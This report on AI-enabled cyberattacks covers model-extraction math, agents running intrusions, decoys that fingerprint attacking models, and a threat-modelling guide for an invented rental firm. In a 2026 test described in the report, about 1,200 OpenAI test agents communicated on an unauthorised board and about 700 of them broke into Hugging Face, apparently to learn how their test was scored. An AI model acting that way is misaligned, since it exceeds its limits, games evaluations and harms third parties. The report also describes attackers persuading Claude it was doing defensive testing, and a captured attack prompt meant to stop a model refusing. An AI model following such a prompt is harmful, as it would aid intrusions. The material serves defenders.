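The clearest theft by mathematics is in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by giving a score to every entry in its vocabulary. In the last step it computes these scores as

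z = W × h

where h is a list of d internal numbers, W is a table of weights with a row for each vocabulary entry, and z is the list of scores. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, but d may be only one or two thousand. However long the lists of scores are, they can therefore vary in only d independent directions. An attacker who collects more than d of them can count these directions, which reveals d, and can then work out W up to an unknown change of coordinates.

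The interfaces didn't return complete lists of scores, but the researchers reconstructed them by using an option that let customers raise the scores of chosen words. For under 20 dollars, they recovered all of W for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that d was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. W is only one of a model's many layers. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

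Researchers carried out all three of these attacks, so none is evidence of what criminals do. The attacks do suggest when a mathematical approach would be worth the effort. A spam filter or fraud detector is the barrier, so an attacker has to get past the model and may gain from studying it closely. An attacker who wants the documents behind a support assistant can usually go around the model. Experts may be wrong about how soon this will change. Most of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was highly uncertain.

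### Why so few targeted attacks are on record

Honeypots record hundreds of thousands of opportunistic attacks, but nothing comparable exists for targeted ones. Each targeted attack has a single victim, who may not notice or report it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. RAND concludes that counting only detected attacks systematically underestimates how common and how feasible advanced attacks are. That is probably right, but outsiders can't check the experts' testimony, and the experts agreed much less about what the most capable attackers could do than about what less capable ones could do.

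Published cases overrepresent attacks by testers and attacks that leave logs. Aim Labs and Cathedral are security companies that gain from publicity, while a thief would have kept quiet. The campaigns against Claude were hostile, by Anthropic's account, but they went through Anthropic's own interface and left millions of records there. Bribing an employee or overhearing a conversation might leave no record. Published cases are therefore weak evidence of how often attackers go through people, the route that most worried RAND's workshop participants.

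Missing evidence also leaves room to guess that others have carried out an attack. After the unauthorised use of Mythos, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert named Lindner, who reasoned that if a random online forum could get in, China had already done so. A US official suggested more cautiously, about Cathedral, that if a new startup could do this, China might not be far behind. The ease of an attack is a good reason to prepare for it, but it doesn't show that anyone else has carried it out.

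## How AI agents make tailored attacks cheaper

In Herley's cost model, a targeted attacker needs unusually valuable victims because a person has to do new work for each one. Language models can now do much of this work, so an attacker may be able to afford individual attention for thousands of victims instead of only a few.

### Breadth or depth

In May 2025 Carlini and colleagues described the choice that attackers had faced until then. They could go for depth and put great effort into one valuable target, such as a bank, or go for breadth and run a cheap attack that earned a little from each of a million victims. They could almost never do both. The paper argues that language models remove part of this choice for criminals who want money, and gives the value of an attack to such a criminal as

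value = (profit per exploit) × (number of victims) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

Here the profit per exploit is what the attacker makes from each victim, after the cost of turning access into money.

A model can raise an attacker's profit by treating each victim differently. Ransomware encrypts all of a victim's files and demands payment to decrypt them, because nearly everyone wants their files back. Some victims would pay more to keep a particular email private. A criminal with 10,000 infected computers has no time to look for such emails, but a model can read all the email on every computer.

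A model can also make vulnerabilities cheaper to find by searching for simple flaws in obscure programs that nobody has thought worth checking. An attack then needs fewer victims to break even. Suppose an exploit costs 1,000 dollars to develop and earns 25 cents per victim. It breaks even at 4,000 victims, so a program with a few hundred users isn't worth studying. If a model cuts the development cost to 50 dollars, the exploit breaks even at 200 victims, and the attacker can repeat the process on other small programs.

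The same reasoning applies to the hypothetical scan of 5,000 inference servers. Paying people to search every server would have cost $100,000. If a model could do it for 50 cents a server, the search would cost $2,500, and three documents worth $1,000 each would cover it.

Models' mistakes matter less to criminals than to most users. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the income. Carlini and colleagues expected models to make much less difference to states, which already have the staff and money for sophisticated attacks.

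### What the 2025 experiments found

Carlini and colleagues tested the first half of the argument on half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. The emails stood in for what an intruder might find on hacked computers. A conventional Google tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct.

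The conventional tool processed the whole collection for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The paper estimates that the model was worth the extra money if a password was worth more than 40 cents to the attacker. The emails date from around 2002, when people shared passwords by email more often, so comparing the tools is more informative than the number of passwords.

The model's advantage was larger in other languages. The researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into several languages. In Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found less than a tenth as many passwords as in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6%, which would help an attacker who can't read the victim's language.

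In a harder test, models had to find information that no search for patterns could. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given all of each employee's emails and described everyone that person was writing to. It correctly worked out that one employee was having an affair with a colleague. This is much closer to what a human blackmailer would do, but processing the whole collection this way would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. None of the other models the researchers tried could do it reliably.

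For the second half of the argument, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe. The test cost 270 dollars, or 90 dollars for each severe flaw, which they thought was too much for software with so few users. The model also couldn't build working exploits. They concluded that all the attacks in the paper were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now".

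The paper cites an estimate that the price of a given level of model performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years, depending on the task. If this continued, the extension test would cost about 85 dollars in December 2026 at the slowest rate and 7 or 8 dollars at the fastest. An attacker who uses a hijacked server or a stolen key pays nothing for the model.

The abilities of AI agents have changed more clearly. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that by November 2026 Google had found an AI agent that wrote and launched exploits without human involvement. Discoveries of new software flaws also surged that year, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes the surge mostly to AI. The Enron and Chrome results are therefore best read as a record of what models could do in early 2025.

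### Attacks that AI agents have run

The first large case was a targeted campaign. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss.

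Anthropic later compared this campaign with other misuse of its models and gave it the highest possible risk score, although the attackers had used no more techniques than medium-risk groups. They stood out because they had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another. The case is evidence against the expectation that states would gain little from models, since this group chose to have a model do most of its work, but it doesn't show that the group achieved anything its own staff could not have done.

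Criminals have used agents to attack many targets. ITPro describes a case from Google in which someone took over an organisation's cloud machines and ran a group of agents on them. Using a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions, the attacker planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) described attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. In one of its cases, Russian-speaking hackers used a system called "exploit_agent" to run what Google considers the first fully automated cyberattack, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

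Another agent runs on its victims' own AI models. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the security company Symantec captured the agent's entire prompt in the summer of 2026, when its operators mistook a Symantec decoy for an unprotected AI service. In the prompt, the operators instructed the model to find new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The prompt came with descriptions of about 74 tools and a long passage meant to stop the model from refusing.

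This extends LLMjacking by using the stolen model to plan attacks on the next victims. The decoy never ran the instructions, so the capture shows what the operators wanted but not how well an ordinary hijacked model would have followed them. Many exposed servers run small models that would probably lose track of the task long before step 100,000.

Ready-made tools have spread quickly too. The most common is ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework in which a language model directs the attack from the operator's own server. Researchers find copies of it by scanning for its browser icon, often on its default port, much as attackers find AI servers. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports that scans on 23 November 2026 found about 4,200 exposed copies of 15 such frameworks. ARTEX usually made up about 70% of the copies found.

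The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) also gives a figure of about 4,200, but for ARTEX alone. That figure covers a week, while Shadowserver's covers a day. Half of ARTEX consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, so a weekly count includes many that a daily count misses.

ARTEX's developer withdrew the code from GitHub on 8 October. Researchers had seen 831 exposed consoles between June and the withdrawal, and they saw another 7,596 by 24 November. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day of the withdrawal, and users had copied it more than 6,900 times by 24 November. The translation probably accounts for only a minority of the new consoles, because about 80% of all consoles with a readable title were in Chinese and 19% were in English. The security company ThreatBook also discontinued its tool CyberStrikeAI after attackers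 abused it, but independent copies remain available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

These counts include more than attackers, because security teams use the same frameworks to test their own systems and many of the ARTEX consoles belong to researchers. At least a tenth of an earlier set of more than 1,400 exposed copies appeared alongside other malicious tools, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. Over two weeks in November, Shadowserver's decoys received attacks from just over 80 addresses that were running one of the frameworks, about 2% of the number exposed on a single day. The true share of attackers must be higher, since many operators send their traffic through other people's addresses, and careful ones don't leave a console exposed.

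The best evidence that agents combine breadth with depth is a campaign described in *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026). The two Wiz researchers linked one operator, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November 2026. At each, the operator's agents tried stolen keys, public sign-up pages, open storage and login systems in parallel. In one successful attack, they used stolen credentials to read private code, then moved into the company's cloud systems and copied the secrets they found. Meanwhile, they used a stolen access token to take full control of a group of the company's servers.

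McCarthy and Ramati call such campaigns "seemingly opportunistic", which fits how the operator chose victims. But the work after the break-in depended on how this company had arranged its systems, and until recently a skilled person would have had to do it. Work tailored to one victim is therefore becoming a weaker sign of a targeted attack. It still helps to ask whether the attacker would have moved on if the first weakness had been missing, and this operator probably would have.

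Agents can also be thorough when an attacker chooses the victim. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in hours. McCarthy and Ramati report that a Chinese state-aligned group called Storm-0940 tried to use ARTEX to reach other companies through their software suppliers.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

A defender who suspects that an AI agent is carrying out an attack may want to identify the agent's model and its harness, the program that gives the model tools and carries out its commands. This information can help the defender link attacks, test defences against the software attackers use, and alert the model's provider.

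Evidence about the AI agent behind an attack is hard to get, because the defender sees only the requests that reach the server. Unit 42 once identified a campaign's model as DeepSeek and its harness as Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed the logs. Earlier decoys used prompt injection defensively, with hidden text telling the agent to reveal itself, but agents increasingly recognise and ignore such text.

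*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of decoy. The title refers to a biblical story in which people revealed where they came from by how they pronounced a word. The decoy offers something an attacker would want, such as a key for installing software on a company's machines. It first asks the agent to name its model as part of setting up the connection, then requires it to write something, such as a short record explaining a change to the system. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so a program can compare the text with samples from known models and pick the closest match.

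Other steps reveal the harness. The decoy can leave a request unanswered to measure how long the harness waits before it times out. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model by replacing them with a mask, and an agent that later tries to log in with the mask shows that it is running in such a harness.

The researchers define how well a step g separates attackers as

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A), g(B))]

A and B are two different combinations of model and harness, and g(A) is the probability distribution of what an attacker with combination A enters at that step. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. E is the average over all pairs of combinations. δ ranges from 0, when every attacker enters the same thing, to 1, when no two combinations ever produce the same input and a single step identifies the attacker. Opening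 a front page scores near 0, and a free-text form should score much higher.

In tests with 15 models, the method identified the correct model 90 to 92% of the time on two decoys, compared with about 7% for random guessing. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the correct harness 92% of the time. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

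The researchers ran these attacking agents themselves. A criminal might use a model outside the set of 15, and the writing comparison would then return the most similar of the 15. Agents can also avoid decoys. The paper mentions one that recognised common honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed what to look for, and 19% of the time without the list. A correct answer identifies only the software. McCarthy and Ramati stress that many unrelated people use ARTEX, so two attacks with the same model and harness may have nothing else in common.

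### An attack that no person chose

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

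This was close to a targeted attack by the definition used here, because the agents directed a great deal of effort at one organisation, Hugging Face. If they were trying to find out how their test was scored, they presumably attacked Hugging Face as the likely source of that information, and breaking into another company with weaker security would not have helped. But no person had chosen Hugging Face as the target, and nobody stood to make money from the attack.

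The economic reasoning that helps a company judge its risk would have failed here. Hugging Face could have listed everyone who might profit from its data, and every state with an interest in it, without thinking of agents trying to score higher on another company's test. Cost would not have deterred the agents either, because OpenAI was paying for the computing power and they had no evident reason to economise. A criminal, by contrast, could hardly pay 700 people to work on one intrusion for something with no resale value.

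The attack also came from a company that had no wish to harm the victim, so much of the responsibility for prevention falls on whoever runs such tests. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. An organisation in Hugging Face's position can't control how others contain their agents, but it can consider which of its systems an agent might have a reason to enter, including those that wouldn't interest a thief.

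### How far the economics have changed

Most of the traffic that decoys record is still simple. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, and the majority looked for available models, tried stolen keys or searched for exposed configuration files, according to Markovic. This matches the earlier honeypot studies and suggests that sophisticated agents account for a small part of the traffic, but the evidence is limited because an agent's first requests are simple too. The decoy that captured the 100,000-step instructions did so only because the operators mistook it for a real model.

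Getting into more machines also doesn't guarantee more money. In February 2026 the security company Darktrace described malware, written entirely by AI, that exploited React2Shell, a flaw in web software. The company concluded that even people with little skill could now produce working attack tools quickly. Apostol (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Malware Exploits React2Shell Vulnerability as LLM-Assisted Cyberattacks Target Cloud Infrastructure* that the malware infected more than 90 machines but earned very little.

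The Enron test likewise showed that a model could discover an affair, but not that the employee would have paid to keep it secret or that a criminal could have collected the money safely. Models may also help with these steps, since they can write threats and negotiate in any language. Until there is evidence that criminals are making money this way, the case for a rise in profit per exploit is weaker than the case for a fall in the cost of breaking in.

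Carlini and colleagues suggest that defenders use the same models to warn people about attacks nobody has seen before, although an attacker might be able to write text that misleads the defending model. They also suggest that AI companies monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic's disruption of GTG-1002 shows that a provider can do this, but providers can't see what people do with models they run on their own machines or on hijacked servers.

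According to Markovic, one of the frameworks in Google's report exploited flaws that already had fixes, so those exploits would not have worked against an organisation that had installed the fixes. Cheap agents mainly shorten the time an organisation has to install them.

These agents are also easy to notice, at least for now. Otto reports that Google's researchers found such tools sacrifice stealth for speed. Blocking addresses does little good, since the operator that McCarthy and Ramati tracked used more than 220 against a single target. But the agents tried long lists of passwords, created test accounts and often put the word "pentest" in the names of things they made. Operators can easily remove the labels, but it would be harder to make an agent try fewer ways in without losing some of the speed that makes it cheap.

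## How to build a threat model that covers both kinds of attacker

AI agents have made it so much easier to study and attack targets individually that even a small company may be singled out. Its threat model therefore has to cover both opportunistic and targeted attackers, and record which of them the company has decided not to defend against. Building one takes eight steps: list the assets, draw the data flows and trust boundaries, list the entry points, choose the attackers, trace their routes, rate the routes, decide what to do about each, and revisit the result. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American non-profit MITRE, publishes a similar procedure that begins with the questions "What are we working on?" and "What could go wrong?"

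The example here is an invented 200-person company that rents out construction machinery. Its Ollama server runs free models that sort scanned delivery notes. A LiteLLM gateway holds its keys for two model providers. An AI agent reads customers' emails, looks up their bookings and drafts replies for staff to send. It can also change a delivery date or address by itself.

### Assets, data flows and entry points

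Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends starting with assets, not attacks, and warns that teams tend to neglect abstract assets such as trust or correctness. The rental firm would probably think first of its provider keys, customer records and processors. Booking accuracy is easier to forget because delivery addresses are hardly secret, but a thief could steal an excavator by changing one. The models on the Ollama server need protection only from alteration, since anyone can download a copy.

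Microsoft also advises teams to decide early what the system must never do. For example, a firm might decide that its agent must never send a machine to a new address without a person's approval.

The firm next draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the programs, data stores and outside parties, and the information that moves between them. It marks a trust boundary wherever information passes between parts with different privileges. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, defines eight such boundaries. It treats every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside one are secure. This assumption keeps the analysis manageable, but it is unsafe when an attacker has already got inside a boundary and can spend months exploring.

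The diagram has to show the system as it runs, which may differ from the design documents. For example, an engineer at the firm might have changed Ollama's settings to reach the server from home, leaving it open to anyone on the internet while the documents still describe it as private. The diagram should also show where the agent combines a customer's email with the firm's own instructions before sending both to the model. Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a security boundary because a model can mistake outside text for an instruction.

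Entry points are the places where an outsider can cross a boundary. Hammouchi and Lenzini distinguish services that attackers find through open ports from those they reach with a credential. This distinction matters for the gateway because someone with a stolen provider key can spend the firm's money without accessing its network. The firm's list of entry points would include the Ollama and gateway ports, the customer inbox, the provider keys, and its employees and contractors.

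Suppliers belong on the list too. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019) tells developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and its provider. The rental firm doesn't train models, but it depends similarly on whoever publishes the models it downloads.

### Three ways to rank attackers

*How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, describes Cyber Prep, a MITRE method that rates an attacker's capability, intent and targeting, each from 1 to 5. Capability covers resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Intent covers what the attacker wants, how strongly they want it, and what consequences they hope to avoid. Targeting covers how narrowly and persistently they pursue one organisation. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* uses the same three factors, with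 almost the same descriptions, on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

An attacker whose targeting is rated "very low" may have no particular organisation in mind. At "low", the attacker picks a class of valuable organisations and takes whatever opportunities arise within it. From "moderate" upwards, the attacker persistently pursues specific organisations. The line between opportunistic and targeted attackers therefore falls between "low" and "moderate", although "low" includes borderline cases, such as an attacker who studies software that only a few hospitals run.

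An attacker's ratings for capability, intent and targeting can point to different levels of threat. In an example from Bodeau and colleagues, an extremist group wants to disrupt critical infrastructure. It researches several potential targets and chooses one with a reputation for poor security, so it can use existing exploits and save its new ones. The group scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. An organisation might use the highest score and prepare for a level 5 attacker, or use the lowest and prepare for level 3. Cyber Prep permits both, provided the organisation weighs the factors the same way for every attacker. The 4 for targeting is debatable, since the group would probably have chosen another target if this one had been well defended.

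RAND's operational-capacity classes instead describe the size of an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give these upper limits for each class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professionals; capable groups making untargeted or low-priority attacks |
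| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Untargeted attacks appear only in the two lowest classes. RAND calls the second of these, OC2, "professional opportunistic efforts", but the name fits only part of the class, because a lone professional could spend several weeks attacking one chosen company. OC3 includes insiders, who may have little money or skill but already have access. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment.

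Hammouchi and Lenzini designed their decoy, InferD, for five classes of attacker, ordered from the most common to the most sophisticated. Indiscriminate scanners send a few fixed requests to every machine and rarely return. Fingerprinters catalogue models and versions. Credential abusers try stolen or guessed keys, and exploit operators send code written for particular flaws. Agentic actors hold long sessions in which they call tools or feed what they have captured back through a model. The scheme doesn't distinguish opportunistic from targeted attackers, because none of the classes depends on how the attacker chose the victim. It also omits anyone who never contacts the server, such as a person bribing an employee.

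The schemes differ most in how they classify skilled attackers who don't care whom they hit. For example, a gang might write an elaborate key-stealing program and run it against every exposed gateway. Under RAND's definitions, this campaign is OC1 or OC2, although the same gang could mount an OC3 operation against a single bank. On NIST's scales, the gang has at least moderate capability but very low targeting. Hammouchi and Lenzini would class the gang as an exploit operator, near the sophisticated end of their list.

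The firm can use a targeting score to help judge whether an attacker will try again after a failure, RAND's classes to estimate how much effort it has to withstand, and InferD's classes to help sort what appears in its logs. It should treat RAND's budgets with some caution, because AI agents increase what one person can do in a week.

The firm decides to plan for people who scan the internet, a fraudster who studies its business, and a dishonest employee. It decides not to plan for states because it has nothing a state is likely to want, and it records both the decision and the reason.

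### Tracing the routes

The firm can find an opportunistic attacker's routes by working forward from each entry point, since that attacker starts with whatever is open. It should also work backwards from each asset, asking how somebody might get it, because a targeted attacker starts with the asset. It can record the answers in an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), another study of a healthcare assistant, uses trees that include defences as well as attacks, which makes a branch with no defence easier to notice.

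STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft, is most useful for working forward. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The firm checks every part of its diagram for each of these threats. Somebody could spoof a customer's email address, tamper with a model on the Ollama server, or extract keys from the gateway. A stranger's prompts could keep the server too busy for staff to use. Repudiation means someone can plausibly deny an action, which would be easy if the agent and the booking staff shared an account. Elevation of privilege covers an email that gets the agent to use rights the sender doesn't have.

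STRIDE lists general kinds of threat, but not the methods attackers use. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues those methods, covering both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. Elzer and colleagues explain that it divides attacks into tactics (the attacker's objectives) and techniques (the actions that achieve them). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates mature threats from emerging ones. The firm could start with mature techniques for opportunistic attackers, who usually prefer methods that already work, and add emerging ones for targeted attackers. For the ordinary parts of the system, such as the web application, it can use ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attack techniques.

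The software-security foundation OWASP publishes a *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which works best as a final check for gaps. According to SC Media, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, the disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. The other seven are supplier risks, poisoned data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and careless handling of a model's output. Under "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power than it can safely have, the firm should ask why its agent can change an address at all. Under "unbounded consumption", it should look for missing limits on what a thief could spend. The list doesn't cover a bribed employee or a stolen laptop, so it can't replace the attack tree.

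### Rating the routes and deciding

In its guide, NIST divides likelihood into the chance that somebody starts an attack and the chance that the attack then does harm. NIST tells assessors not to expect attacks from adversaries who aren't actively targeting the organisation. Read literally, this rule would exclude every scanner, but the first probes reached Hammouchi and Lenzini's unadvertised server within hours. The firm should assume that somebody will attack any service it runs on the open internet.

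NIST lets organisations combine the chance that an attack happens with the chance that it succeeds in several ways, including taking the higher value, the lower value or a weighted average. The choice can change which threat ranks higher. Suppose a well-patched gateway has a 95% chance of being attacked this year, but only a 4% chance that any of the attacks succeeds. There is also a 10% chance that a fraudster tries to redirect a machine, and a 50% chance that the attempt succeeds. Taking the higher value gives 95% for the gateway and 50% for the fraud. Multiplying gives the probability that an attack both happens and succeeds, which is 3.8% for the gateway and 5% for the fraud.

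The chance of success also depends on how often the attacker tries. In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) adapted STRIDE to generative AI and tested their method on a chatbot in a sandbox, where the resulting defences cut the share of successful attacks from 80% to 15%. That helps a lot against an attacker who sends one message to every chatbot and moves on. But if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the firm should still assume that a persistent attacker is more likely to succeed.

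Microsoft objects to ranking risks by likelihood multiplied by harm, because a one-in-a-million failure can happen thousands of times a day in a system used worldwide. It recommends ranking by harm alone and using likelihood to choose the response, with automated controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones. The rental firm's agent handles perhaps 300 emails a day, so a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once in nine years. But an attacker can search for the one email in a million that works, so a failure rate measured on ordinary mail is a poor guide to the risk from a deliberate attack.

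Incident records are a limited guide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is first on OWASP's list although relatively few incidents are on record. The list's 2026 edition also used data from thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. This supports limiting the agent's powers first, although Zenity sells security for agents.

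The table gives the firm's ratings for the next year if it changes nothing. "High" means a likelihood above 50%, "medium" 10 to 50%, "low" 1 to 10%, and "very low" below 1%. The ratings are invented, for a case where the gateway is reachable from the internet and months behind on updates.

| Route | Attacker | Likelihood | Harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses or alters models through the open Ollama port | Opportunistic, OC1 | Near certain | Moderate | Close the port |
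| A program steals provider keys through a gateway flaw | Opportunistic, OC1 or OC2 | High | High | Move the gateway to a private network, patch quickly, cap spending |
| A thief resells a provider key found on an employee's laptop | Opportunistic, OC1 or OC2 | Medium | High | Cap spending, replace keys regularly |
| A mass email carries hidden instructions for any agent that reads it | Opportunistic, OC1 or OC2 | Medium | Low | Keep staff approval for every reply |
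| A fraudster imitates a customer and gets the agent to redirect a machine | Targeted, OC2 | Low | High | Phone the customer before changing an address |
| A rival pays an employee for customer records | Targeted, OC3 | Low | Moderate | Limit bulk exports, accept the remaining risk |
| An intruder copies the models on the Ollama server | Either | Low | None | Accept |
| A state tampers with the firm's hardware | Targeted, OC4 or OC5 | Very low | Moderate | Accept |

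Although the fraud is unlikely, the firm spends staff time checking for it because one success could lose an expensive machine. Address changes are rare enough for staff to phone about each one. Staff couldn't inspect every request to an open port, so the firm closes the port.

Before it decides, the firm should consider what the attacker would do next. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when attackers change their plans to avoid a safeguard. A scanner that finds the Ollama port closed will move on to another company. A fraudster who can't fool the agent may phone the depot instead, so the firm has to apply its rule about new addresses there too.

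### If the firm held valuable weights

Suppose an AI developer asks the firm to test an unreleased model on its Ollama server, and a competitor would pay five million dollars for the weights. If an attempt to steal them had a 5% chance of success, it would be worthwhile at any cost below 250,000 dollars. That amount is far above an OC2 attacker's budget but well within an OC3 group's. This scenario changes four rows of the table.

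| Route | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the models | No harm, accepted | Severe harm, medium likelihood, first priority |
| A stranger reaches the Ollama port | Moderate harm | Severe harm, because a stranger could copy the model without a login |
| A rival pays an employee | Low likelihood, moderate harm | Medium likelihood, severe harm, and the target is now the weights |
| A state tampers with hardware | Very low likelihood, accepted | Low likelihood, severe harm, no longer acceptable without expert advice |

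The rows for the laptop theft, the mass email and the address fraud stay the same, because none of them leads to the weights. The harm in the gateway row also becomes severe if an intruder could move through the network from the gateway to the Ollama server.

The firm could keep most of its old threat model by putting the new model on a separate machine with separate accounts. Bodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations made up of several parts plan for the worst attacker when protecting shared resources, and let each part assess its own attackers. The firm could also refuse the trial, which may be the sensible choice if it can't afford to defend against an OC3 group.

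### Reading intent from logs

NIST advises organisations to keep monitoring the factors behind their ratings and to update the assessment when these change. Logs can reveal an entry point that nobody listed, or show that attackers are trying a route more often than expected. Logs are less reliable for judging intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* calls a technique ambiguous if its visible traces aren't enough to show whether the person using it is malicious. For example, researchers, thieves and the firm's own software all send version requests.

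The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) recommends using peripheral, chain-level and technique-level context to separate malicious from harmless behaviour. For the firm, these could be, respectively, the account and time of day, the requests before and after, and the details of the request itself. The same evidence can also help to separate targeted from opportunistic attacks.

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should count:

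odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | targeted) / P(evidence | opportunistic)

Suppose the gateway receives an unusual probe, and one in 1,000 such probes is targeted. The odds that this probe is targeted are then 1 to 999. The probabilities below are invented.

| Evidence | If targeted | If opportunistic | Ratio | Chance of targeting so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services that track scanning haven't seen the address elsewhere | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.4% |
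| The sender returns from a new address after the firm blocks the first | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2% |
| The sender uses the internal name of the firm's booking database | 30% | 0.1% | 300 | 86% |

An address that is new to tracking services is weak evidence of a targeted attack, since anyone can rent one. Persistence is only slightly stronger evidence, because automated tools also change addresses. The internal name is much stronger evidence, because a program that probes every gateway the same way would rarely have it.

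The 86% depends heavily on that last ratio. If the name appears in an old job advertisement or an error message, an automated tool could have collected it. With a 5% chance of finding the name in an opportunistic probe, the ratio falls to 6 and the final probability to about 11%. The calculation also assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent once the kind of attacker is known, which isn't quite true, since a sender who has just changed address is also likely to be new to the tracking services. If the combined ratio for the first two pieces is 8 instead of 20, the 86% becomes 71%.

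The firm can act before it is certain. If an investigation costs 500 dollars and would prevent a 50,000-dollar loss, it is worthwhile once the chance of a targeted attack exceeds 1%. At 2%, the firm might search its logs for related requests. At 86%, it should replace the gateway's keys, find out how the name leaked and add that leak to its list of routes. A lack of such clues is only weak evidence against a targeted attack, because a careful attacker could send one ordinary request and then target the firm's employees.

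According to Bodeau and colleagues, some organisations assume the harm they can see was the attacker's whole aim, while others assume it was preparation for something larger and that the attacker is holding back better methods. A 200-person firm can't treat every probe as the start of a long campaign, but it could reasonably make that assumption after an intruder has read its contracts.

All of this depends on what the firm records. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) identified the minimum records needed to detect an attack technique. If the agent's log contains only its final replies, nobody can tell whether a wrong address came from a malicious email or a mistake. The firm therefore needs to keep the email, the records the agent retrieved and a log of every tool it used. Logging and human approval add work and can slow the system, according to Microsoft's *Complete AI threat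 modeling*.

The firm should also revisit the threat model when it gives the agent a new tool or installs a new gateway. ATLAS now has monthly releases, and Marshall and colleagues suggest collecting news stories about attacks on similar products.

### Assumptions that undermine a threat model

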